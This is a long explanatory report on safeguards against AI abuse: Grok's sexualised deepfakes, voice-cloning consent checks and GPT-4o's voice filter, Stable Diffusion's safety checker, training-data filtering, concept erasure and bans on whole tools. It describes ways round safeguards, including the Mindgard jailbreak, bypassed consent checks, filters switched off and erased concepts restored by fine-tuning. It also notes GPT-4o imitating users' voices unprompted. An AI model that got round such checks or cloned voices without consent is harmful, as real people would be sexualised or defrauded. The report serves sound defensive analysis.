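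The 3% figure does not measure how often Grok refused abusive requests, because Fontana and colleagues kept only conversations that contained a generated image and so did not count requests that ended in refusal. The figure would be about 3% whether Grok had refused about half of 3,000 abusive requests in the sampled conversations or 99% of 150,000.

The confirmed cases show where the January block was weak. Replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, the edit X had specifically promised to prevent, appeared in only 5.2% of them. More revealing clothing appeared in 60.4%, sexualised outfits in 54.1%, and the removal of clothing or increased nudity in 42.2%. Most cases fell into several of these categories. Users may also have made fewer bikini requests because they knew these would fail. But many users obtained sexualised pictures of real people without asking for a bikini.

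A filter for forbidden words or nudity will miss many of these edits because each change can seem harmless by itself. Fontana and colleagues recommend that safeguards check the whole conversation, including the original photograph, earlier requests and the finished picture. This would probably catch more abuse but require more judgement, and it could block more legitimate edits of clothes.

An AI model classified 22.7% of the targets as private people, but its labels for public role were right only 52% of the time. The researchers think the true share of private people is probably higher. The model was far more reliable at classifying apparent gender, and it labeled 80.9% of the targets as feminine.

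A minority of users made most of the pictures. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one confirmed case were responsible for 56.2% of all cases, including 20.3% from the nine most active users.

If X had banned every user immediately after a first confirmed case, and none had returned with a new account, 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) would have been prevented. Bans would not have prevented the other 839, because each was a user's first case in the sample. The real benefit might have been larger, since some of those users had probably made earlier pictures that the researchers did not collect. The paywall should have made bans more effective, because banned users would have had to pay for a new subscription to return.

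### Why 65% and 3% cannot be subtracted

The 65% figure for January and the 3% figure for March measure different things, so they do not show that the share of sexualised images in Grok's output fell by that much.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From December 29 to about January 8 | February 19 to March 27 |
| Who could get pictures from the Grok account | Everyone, for nearly the whole period | Subscribers |
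| What was sampled | Individual pictures | Conversations containing a generated picture |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual pose or revealing clothing | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Who classified it | An AI tool | An AI model, then a person |
| Share | 65% | About 3% |

A picture of an invented woman on a beach, made from a text prompt, would count towards the 65% but not the 3%. The center would almost certainly have found more than 3% if it had repeated its method in March, and Fontana and colleagues would probably have found less than 65% if they had applied theirs in early January.

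The abusive share of pictures can also change differently from the number of victims. If the paywall drove away honest users faster than abusers, that share would rise even while the number of abusive pictures fell. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot determine whether the problem grew or shrank. AI Forensics found a fall from about half to below 10%, which is better evidence of a change, though its data cover only clothing and end in mid-January.

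### Later tests and the product at the end of 2026

In March, X added a setting that lets people stop Grok from altering a picture when they upload it, according to Social Media Today. As with OpenAI's opt-out for public figures, people have to know about the setting and use it. It presumably can't stop someone from saving the picture and uploading it elsewhere. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* described the setting as only a step forward.

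In April, NBC News reporters found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women that Grok had made and users had posted on X during the previous month. None of the women were naked, and none appeared to be minors. *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* also says that the number on X appeared to have fallen significantly since January. Grok declined or ignored many of the requests the reporters saw. Most of the posts disappeared after NBC contacted xAI, which suggests that X could recognise them once alerted.

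Genevieve Oh, an independent analyst of deepfakes, told NBC she believed Grok was still the world's largest generator of such images, probably producing more than all other "nudifier" tools combined. She had not finished her research, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. She could be right even if the number of such images on X fell sharply, because much of Grok's output is private.

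In June WIRED found explicit pictures of famous women on Grok's own website, and xAI removed the ones it had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that xAI had not built in adequate protections from the start. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that the commissioner had seen no evidence that the new limits worked.

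In July Mindgard, the security company that had got sexualised pictures from ChatGPT, said it had used the same approach to get nude and violent pictures from Grok. Its founder said the method could be adapted to real people. Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried the prompt, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. So Grok had filters that stopped some attempts by then, but neither Mindgard nor the journalists reported a success rate.

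xAI also began pursuing abusers in court. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that it sued a man in July over sexualised images of adults and children. A lawsuit may deter others and remove a persistent offender, but it comes after the pictures exist.

By November xAI had become a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia and Oregon sued it and related companies on November 23. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to attract users. Both states also say the companies misled consumers about Grok's protections. The cases are unresolved, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

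SpaceX Super Intelligence still offers image generation and relies on filters to prevent abuse. In a statement responding to the lawsuits, it said that Grok should refuse every request for explicit pictures of real people or of minors, and that it keeps testing and adjusting the filters as abusers change tactics (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The statement describes how Grok is meant to behave, without showing how well the filters work. It also mentions only explicit images, whereas the January rule covered revealing clothing, so a picture of a classmate in a bikini might break that rule without being explicit.

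Protection was weaker outside X partly for legal reasons. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers X, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the act did not then cover Grok's own app and website, so regulators could press X to restrict the public account while the same capabilities remained available elsewhere. The EU opened an investigation into X on January 26, and it was still unresolved on December 3. That day, Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools had taken effect on December 2.

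## Voice cloning: OpenAI's preset voices and the open services

Voice cloning means generating new speech in the voice of a particular person. In late 2022, OpenAI built a model that could do this but withheld it from the public, while several smaller companies sold cloning to almost anyone who signed up. Voice cloning is therefore a good test of whether one company can reduce abuse by withholding a feature that others offer. Fraud statistics don't settle the question, because they don't record which tool a scammer used.

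### What cloning needs, and who wants it

OpenAI's Voice Engine needs only a text and a 15-second recording of a speaker to read the text in that person's voice. The company's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned how different people would say a given text by training on recordings paired with transcripts. It generates speech by starting with random noise and removing the noise step by step until the result closely matches how the person in the sample would speak. It needs no extra training for each new voice.

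The short sample matters most to people who have few recordings of themselves. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes a young patient who lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Her doctors restored her voice using audio from a school project video. A preset voice could not have done this, though it is good enough for reading a blog post aloud. Other early testers used Voice Engine to give non-verbal people less robotic voices and to translate videos while keeping the original speaker's voice.

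A short sample is just as useful to an impostor, who can often find 15 seconds of a stranger's speech online. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes a call that Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, got from his tearful "son", who said he had been in a car accident and was in jail. A second man, posing as the son's attorney, asked Schildhorn to wire money. A call from his real son stopped Schildhorn before he sent any.

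### Preset voices and the filter behind them

OpenAI first used Voice Engine in products that offered only preset voices, made with professional actors. These were ChatGPT's Voice Mode in September 2023 and a speech service for developers that November. It also began testing custom voices privately with a few partners. In March 2024, it announced those tests and said it would not release the model widely for the time being.

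The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI added a watermark to the audio and monitored how the partners used it. The company also argued that any wide release should include a check that the speaker is knowingly taking part and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

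GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT that year, made it harder to withhold voice cloning. The model both takes in and produces speech, so every spoken conversation gives it a sample of someone's voice. In rare cases during testing, it began imitating the user without being asked. Leaving out an upload button could not prevent this, so OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices and added an output filter. The filter compares the speech with the chosen preset as the model produces it and blocks the output if they don't match.

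OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gives the filter's results:

| Language of conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The filter caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, and only about one flag in 20 to 25 was a false alarm. The test clips included other preset voices, moments when the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human speakers. But OpenAI didn't say how many clips it used, so the filter's perfect recall is hard to interpret. If the tests contained 300 deviations, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% even though the filter caught them all.

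Precision is probably lower in daily use, because real deviations are rare. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter might disconnect conversations unnecessarily in languages other than English. These disconnections are a nuisance, but the user can start again, so it makes sense to accept some false alarms in return for very high recall.

The filter's task is unusually easy because OpenAI has recordings of the correct voice. The software only has to check whether the output sounds like that speaker, without identifying any other voice. An impostor would also have trouble defeating the filter, because the speech would have to match the preset voice in the software's comparison but sound like the victim to a listener.

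A cloning service has a much harder problem because almost any voice could belong to a legitimate customer, and a recording sounds the same whether the speaker or a stranger uploads it. A blocklist helps protect presidents and film stars, since the service can obtain samples of their voices in advance, but it won't have samples of private individuals.

A voice-cloning service can make consent easier to check by asking for a recording of the speaker agreeing to the clone, then confirming that the voice matches the sample. The service cannot tell from the sample alone whether the speaker gave permission, but it can compare two recordings, much as GPT-4o's filter does. Sora's recorded cameos used a similar idea for faces. The check fails if an impostor can supply a convincing fake statement.

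### What the commercial services checked

ElevenLabs, one of the best-known cloning companies, offered a quick clone from a short sample and a more realistic one that required the speaker to pass a voice check. In 2024 it began blocking clones of some political candidates, and it said it could trace generated audio to the account that made it. These measures resemble the ones OpenAI had recommended, but the voice check, the strictest of them, did not apply to the quick clones.

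In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports said that four of the six voice cloning products it had reviewed lacked basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). The testers used existing audio of an employee, and these four products accepted a ticked box or a similar promise that the customer had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Claburn, a reporter for The Register, identifies the companies that asked new customers only for a name and an email address.

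| Service | Evidence of consent | Name and email enough for an account? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customer's promise | No |
| Speechify | Customer's promise | Yes |
| PlayHT | Customer's promise | Yes |
| Lovo | Customer's promise | Yes |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | No |

ElevenLabs did little to check consent but asked for more information about the customer, which could help identify an abuser later. Descript did more to check consent but asked for less information about the customer. A company would need both kinds of check to prevent abuse and trace it.

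The two stronger consent checks were not reliable either. Consumer Reports easily got past Resemble AI's check, according to NBC Miami. NBC Miami called Descript's somewhat effective, but IT Brew reported that it was also easy to bypass. Neither article gives a success rate. The review shows that unauthorised cloning was readily available in early 2025, but not how many customers did it.

Speechify seems to have added another check by the following year. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, addressed a complaint about the company to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) says that Speechify had begun asking the speaker to read a script, but that this did not establish consent. Testers got around the check and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure.

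The testers also asked for speech based on known scams, including a fake tax demand and a call from a grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. Speechify generated all the scam messages that the complaint lists. The complaint is an argument for legal action, and it doesn't report how many attempts the testers made. Still, even a simple text filter should have caught some of these messages, whichever voice was used.

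### Tracing the Biden robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, concluded that the caller had used ElevenLabs' technology, and ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account responsible. Investigators separately used telephone companies' records to trace the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who admitted commissioning them. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

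Identifying the tool and the person behind the robocalls made punishment possible, but only after voters had heard the message. The calls reached thousands of people and left recordings for experts to analyse. Tracing would work less well against ordinary fraud, because a scammer who phones one person may leave no recording.

The case is also direct evidence of substitution. OpenAI had kept its cloning model unreleased for more than a year, but the people behind the robocall used another company's tool. Two and a half years later, although one company had blocked the cloning of candidates' voices, the Consumer Federation of America was still able to use another company's service, Speechify, to clone Biden's voice from a speech and have the clone repeat the robocall's message.

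### What the fraud figures can show

The FBI's annual internet crime report counted AI-related scams for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. These figures cover every use of AI, including fake profiles, written messages and videos, so they are far too broad to estimate voice-cloning fraud.

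| Type of AI-related scam | Reported losses in 2025 | How a cloned voice might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | Fake endorsements by celebrities or executives |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | Calls requesting a payment |
| Romance and confidence, including distress calls | $19 million | Imitating a relative in trouble |
| Employment | $13 million | Disguising an applicant's voice in an interview |

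Distress calls like the one to Schildhorn are the clearest case of voice cloning in the FBI's report. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Cloning may also have contributed to the much larger losses from investment scams, but the FBI doesn't separate cloned voices from the other AI material that scammers used.

Victims' reports are a poor way to detect voice cloning. They miss cases in which the victim never suspected a clone, and they may include false ones, such as when a frightened parent mistakes a stranger's muffled crying for their child's voice and later assumes that software produced it. Without a recording, it is hard to tell whether a call used a cloned voice.

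Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a survey of 5,173 American adults, estimates that scams of all kinds cost individuals $68 billion in 2025. Only 13% of the scams respondents described were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. If victims reported the same share of distress calls to the FBI, and unreported losses were as large on average as reported ones, total losses from these calls would be nearly $40 million. This is a rough guess, because people who lose more are probably more likely to report it.

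The FTC recorded $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Cheaper voice cloning could have contributed to the rise, but many impostors claim to be from a bank or tax office and don't need to imitate a particular person's voice.

The FBI's section on AI doesn't name any cloning tools, and victims would rarely know which one a caller had used, so the figures can't show whether fraud moved from one company's product to another's. Services could provide better evidence by checking audio from confirmed frauds against their own records and publishing the number of matches.

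### What OpenAI and its rivals offer now

OpenAI no longer withholds cloning completely. Its standard speech service offered 13 built-in voices in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Text to speech*. By October, eligible customers could also create voices from recordings after contacting the sales team. OpenAI requires a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent statement, available in 16 languages, and a separate sample of the same voice lasting no more than 60 seconds. The consent check fails if the speaker departs from the wording. Each organisation can create at most 20 such voices.

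OpenAI combines limited access with the kind of consent check it recommended in 2024. Its instructions to developers include no figures on how often the check accepts an impostor or rejects a genuine speaker.

The check is also a problem for some of the people with the strongest reasons to want a clone, because someone who has already lost their speech can't read the consent statement aloud. The patient whose doctors used a school video would apparently fail the check, and OpenAI's instructions mention no exception. A hospital could confirm a patient's identity and wishes in another way, so an exception for vetted medical providers would restore an important use at little risk.

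Any OpenAI API customer can create a new voice from a written description, without a recording or a consent statement. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person or a child's voice. A description is much less useful than a recording for imitating a private person, because words such as "warm" and "mid-range" describe thousands of people. The feature gives many honest users a distinctive voice without most of the risk of cloning.

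OpenAI's rivals set different conditions on voice cloning. Microsoft requires the speaker to record a statement that gives their name and the name of the company that will use the voice. In May 2026 xAI offered cloning from a clip of up to 120 seconds, and customers could make 30 voices for free. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes no consent step, although the web console for creating voices may include one. xAI offered the feature only in the United States, and not in Illinois, probably because of that state's strict law on biometric data.

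### Less abuse, or abuse with another tool?

OpenAI's decision probably did little to planned fraud except change which company's tool the criminals used. Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month in 2026, and the Consumer Federation of America says the company charged for the full year, $228, in advance. That is a small expense compared with the $5,000 in fake bail that a criminal might hope to collect from a single call. Also, some cloning software is open source, so people with suitable computers can run it without any company's checks.

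Withholding voice cloning may have prevented more of the casual abuse. Many ChatGPT users would never look for a specialist cloning service, but a free cloning button could have led some of them to imitate a teacher or a former partner. Grok's edit button similarly led people to make sexualised pictures once publicity drew attention to it. There is no comparable count for voices, so the size of this benefit is a matter of judgement.

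OpenAI also withheld voice cloning for live conversation, which is more dangerous than a tool that only reads scripts. GPT-4o could reply to speech in about a third of a second on average, according to OpenAI, so with cloning it could have answered a suspicious parent's questions in a child's voice. Withholding this ability in 2024 may have delayed its use in fraud, but any delay would have been temporary, since xAI now lets customers use cloned voices in live conversations.

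Honest users could also use other services. For example, a filmmaker could pay ElevenLabs to clone a consenting actor's voice. A reliable consent check at every commercial service would probably have prevented more fraud than OpenAI's refusal to sell cloning, while still allowing most legitimate uses.

In 2024 OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. This would protect accounts even from voice clones made with software that has no safeguards, but it would not help a parent called by an impostor using a clone of their child's voice.

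## Stable Diffusion: safeguards on a model that users run themselves

Stability AI released its open image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with an output filter that users could switch off. A safeguard that is harder to remove requires changing the model itself, either by leaving material out of the training data or by altering the model after training. Developers have tried both, but users can undo much of the effect by training the model further.

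### The safety checker of 2022

Stability AI's filter, called the safety checker, came without documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the published code. After Stable Diffusion made a picture, a second model called CLIP converted it into a list of numbers (an embedding). OpenAI had trained CLIP to give a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings. The checker compared the picture's embedding with 17 stored ones, each representing a forbidden idea. If it was closer to any of them than a set threshold, the user got a black rectangle instead of the picture.

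The checker also had three "special care" embeddings. If a picture was close to one of these, the checker applied stricter thresholds for the 17 forbidden ideas, but it did not block the picture for that closeness alone.

The developers had published the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three special care concepts described children. The checker therefore did not block violence or gore, even in pictures of children, and it did not restrict realistic pictures of real people. A fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe would pass even if the checker worked as designed.

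The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. It rejected none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". App developers could not easily correct such errors without knowing which words the checker compared images against. Stable Diffusion's developers said they had hidden these words to spare users explicit content. In 2024, *DiffGuard*, which proposed a different filter, still listed the checker's missing documentation as a weakness.

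These faults made no difference to people who did not want a filter. The model, the checker and the program connecting them are all files on the user's own computer. The model works without the checker, so users could leave out a more accurate one just as easily.

The software did little to encourage use of the safety checker. A popular library for running the model did no more than show a warning when the checker was missing, according to a user's post in *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the fast.ai forum. Version 2.0 did not include a checker by default, and the user had to take one from an earlier version for a Twitter bot. The public change history of *stable-diffusion-2*, Stability AI's official download page for the model, includes an entry titled "disable safety checker".

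As the Twitter bot shows, an optional filter can protect people who want it, such as a hobbyist whose bot posts in public or a school that runs the model for its pupils. A company that hosts the model for customers can also make the filter compulsory. Rando and colleagues concluded that selecting the training data carefully would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

### DALL·E 2's filtered training data

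OpenAI had already filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, a model it kept on its own servers. It built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content, starting with a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each. Staff then improved these by labelling images that the classifiers had flagged, many of them wrongly, and images similar to ones the classifiers were known to have missed. Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned images.

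OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant losing many good ones. It reasoned that teaching the model something later would be much easier than making it forget.

The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those did not violate OpenAI's content policy, so OpenAI must have discarded millions of acceptable images. Wrongly removing a training image usually does less harm than wrongly blocking an output, because no user gets a refusal and the model can learn what a hand looks like, for example, from other photographs. The harm is greater when the filters repeatedly remove the same kind of image.

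OpenAI tested the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on all the data and another on the filtered data, with identical settings. The version trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, though OpenAI did not say how much less.

The comparison also showed a side effect of filtering. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI checked the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original images might show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

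OpenAI corrected for this by giving extra weight to the kinds of images that the filters had removed at higher rates. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats but 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. This method brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" within about 1% of their original values. It can't recover the variety of the lost images, because a model learns less from one photograph used twice than from two different ones.

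Filters built for other purposes can have similar effects. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined one that uses CLIP to select training images, and found that it excluded at higher rates data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its data filters less selective, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against women. It could probably take this risk because it also had chat refusals and an output filter that users could not remove. A developer who publishes the weights cannot rely on such safeguards, so loosening the data filter is riskier.

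### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the retreat in 2.1

Stability AI adopted a strict filter on the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the model could not be allowed to generate both children and pornography, because that would be a recipe for disaster. The concern was reasonable, because image generators can combine ideas learned from separate pictures, so a model may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none.

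The filter used a classifier that scored each image on how likely it was to be unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1, which Microsoft describes as conservative in its listing for the later version 2.1. At that threshold, the filter excluded even images with fairly low scores. It probably removed many photographs of swimmers, wrestlers and classical statues, leaving the model with fewer images of bodies to learn from.

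Users soon complained about how version 2.0 drew people. Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, called the filter overly aggressive. Stability AI released version 2.1 on December 7. It had trained the 2.0 model for another 220,000 steps with the filter's threshold raised to 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The new threshold would have allowed a picture with a score of 0.5, which the version 2.0 filter would have removed.

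Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives, and that the model now drew better anatomy and hands. The looser filter probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the extra training could have helped too. OpenAI's GLIDE test is better evidence of what a data filter does, because the two versions it compared differed only in their data.

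Users also found it harder to make pictures of celebrities or imitate named artists in version 2.0. Mostaque attributed these changes to how the new version encoded data and said the company had not filtered out the artists, according to Fortune.

It is also uncertain how much sexual content the strict filter prevented. The forum user with the Twitter bot said it was trivial to produce such content with version 2.0, but this was one person's informal test, and the user gave no success rate.

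Mostaque pointed out that users could train the model on sexual images to restore that ability, The Decoder reported. He was answering artists who felt censored, but abusers could do the same. People could also keep using an earlier version instead of 2.0. Researchers were still running experiments on versions 1.4 and 1.5 in November 2026.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large image generator from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove an ability from a model that is already trained. Concept erasure alters the model so that it no longer generates certain content, such as guns, naked bodies or images in a particular painter's style.

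One common method works on the way these models build a picture. Like OpenAI's Voice Engine, Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, predicting at each step which part of the image is noise. The prediction for the prompt "gun" differs from the prediction for an empty prompt, and that difference steers the picture towards a gun. Erasure trains the model to steer the other way. If *E*(gun) and *E*(empty) are the original model's two predictions, the altered model learns to respond to "gun" with

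*E*(empty) − λ[*E*(gun) − *E*(empty)],

where λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the model steers away. Other methods alter the attention layers, the parts of the model through which the words of a prompt influence the picture.

Concept-erasure methods mostly break the link between a word and a picture without fully removing the concept, according to *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for testing them. It cites earlier research in which training on a few samples restored an erased concept.

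Even training on unrelated images can bring back an erased concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, used seven methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion. They then trained each altered model on four pictures of a dog, as an ordinary user might to generate pictures of a pet. The table shows how often guns appeared before and after one common type of fine-tuning, for the five methods that initially kept that rate below 10% on ordinary prompts. The adversarial prompts were designed to bring the guns back.

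| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE (the researchers' own) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

All the rates for ordinary prompts are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 prompts. If so, ESD went from one gun to twelve, which is very unlikely to be chance, while SHACE went from none to three, which could be chance. A different adversarial test gave mixed results, with ESD's rate falling from 47% to 24% after the dog training. Other types of fine-tuning generally brought back fewer guns on ordinary prompts, and ESD's rate rose to 6% or 10% instead of 24%.

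A good result at release is weak evidence that the erasure will last. Li and colleagues also tested a version of SHACE without its protective step. At first it produced no guns on ordinary prompts, but after the dog training it produced them 34% of the time, a higher rate than any method in the table.

The protective step identifies 30 components of the attention layers that change little during fine-tuning and leaves them untouched during erasure. The idea is that later training tends to restore these components, along with anything erased from them. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Protecting 30 randomly chosen components worked about as well on ordinary prompts, with guns appearing in 4% of images after the dog training. It worked much less well on the adversarial prompts, where guns appeared in 42% of images, compared with 16% for SHACE.

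The dog pictures were a mild test, because a user who wants guns back can train the model on pictures of guns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor existing ones of this type offer a general guarantee against deliberate retraining. Concept erasure therefore can't be relied on to stop someone determined to restore what the developer removed. It is most useful for honest users, such as a business that wants to customise a model without getting unwanted pictures.

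### What offenders use

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, monitors forums where offenders discuss their methods. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These systems run on the offender's own computer, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. The report adds that they are several months behind commercial systems in sophistication, but that experts think the gap is narrowing.

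Offenders also share small add-on files that change what a model can draw. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts examined one forum that offered 202 such models, some trained to reproduce the faces of known victims. One person can train a model and many others can use it, so most offenders don't need the skill to reverse a data filter. Some websites that share altered image models have also made customised models easier to find.

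Some forums advise members against using hosted services such as Grok for this purpose, and a few ban those who try. According to the foundation, these offenders worry that a company could keep records of their activity and identify them. This suggests that monitoring and the threat of being traced deter some of the most committed abusers from using hosted services, though they turn to open models instead.

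The foundation bases its judgement on what its analysts see in particular communities, and does not publish a count of images by model. The judgement probably applies better to organised offenders than to teenagers who use a nudifier app on a classmate. Hosted services can also produce large amounts of harmful material. Grok, for example, is estimated to have produced more than 23,000 sexualised images of children.

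The foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. But 2025 was a low year for still images. Figures in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* imply a total of nearly 7,000 in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

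The foundation's analysts believe some offenders may have switched from images to videos as open-source video models became widely available in 2025. The counts also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, so they don't measure all the material in existence. They do show that the material was still easy to find more than three years after Stability AI first filtered its training data. How much more there would have been without such filters is unclear from the counts, because offenders could choose among many models, including unfiltered ones.

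### What lawful users lose

An output filter on open weights hinders lawful users very little, since an artist whose nude study comes back as a black rectangle can switch the filter off. Removing a capability from the model itself affects everyone who downloads it. A moderator of an online community for making erotic images, quoted by The Decoder, compared the restrictions to a paintbrush that refuses to draw certain things. Users also complained that version 2.0 was worse at drawing people in general, which suggests that the losses went beyond erotic art.

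Filtering nudity and gore out of the training data is likely to hurt medical illustrators more than most artists. The filter may remove photographs of surgery, wounds, childbirth and skin disease, and a model trained on few of them will draw these subjects badly. Medical illustrators need accurate pictures, and rewording the prompt can't make up for the missing training images.

Lawful users can retrain the model too. An illustrator can collect anatomical pictures legally, whereas an offender who trains a model on abuse images has to possess illegal material. Filtering the training data therefore hinders the offender more, at least until someone shares a finished add-on. Lawful users mainly need time and skill, and a small medical publisher may have neither.

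A developer could reduce this loss by publishing a strictly filtered model and keeping a fuller version on its own servers for vetted medical users. Offenders who avoid hosted services because they fear being traced would have little interest in the hosted version. Illustrators would lose some privacy and could not run the fuller model on their own computers, but they would not have to retrain the published model to depict the human body.

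## Bans on whole tools: MrDeepfakes, Civitai and the EU nudification ban

A company that withholds a feature controls only its own product, but lawmakers, payment companies and service providers can put pressure on a whole site or type of tool. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down, and Civitai, a large library of downloadable image models, banned models that imitate real people. In December 2026 a European Union ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs began to apply. Researchers have tracked some of the activity that appeared elsewhere after the 2025 events, providing the most direct evidence so far on whether such abuse stops or moves.

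### A new law and a closure one week apart

MrDeepfakes grew out of an earlier ban. In February 2018 Reddit closed a deepfakes forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to the new site, according to Ding and colleagues. MrDeepfakes allowed only fakes of celebrities. Users could also commission fakes and get technical help there.

On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers both real and computer-generated images and gives sites that host users' content new takedown duties (Rosenfeld and Myers, 2025, *2025 Take It Down Act*). It does not ban the tools that make the images. MrDeepfakes closed on May 5, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Nobody has confirmed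 that the act was the provider's reason.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the House vote and the closure as a single shock and looks for its effects on three other forums. It withholds the names of two to avoid sending them visitors. Website A has 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes of well-known adults. Website B is an imageboard where users tag their own posts, with "AI-generated" among the tags. The third is 4chan's Adult Requests board, where people ask others to make or find sexual material. Of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read there, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake of a real person. The targets were mostly private people, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

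A simple comparison of posts before and after April 28 would have been misleading, because a forum might have been growing anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each section devoted to fakes, they built a forecast from the same site's other pornography sections:

forecast in week *t* = *w*₁*Y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*Y*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*Y*ₙ(*t*)

Each *Y* is the weekly number of posts in one of the other sections. The weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1, and the researchers chose them to make the forecast match the fakes section's weekly post counts from before April 28 as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the gap between the real count and the forecast over the following 23 weeks.

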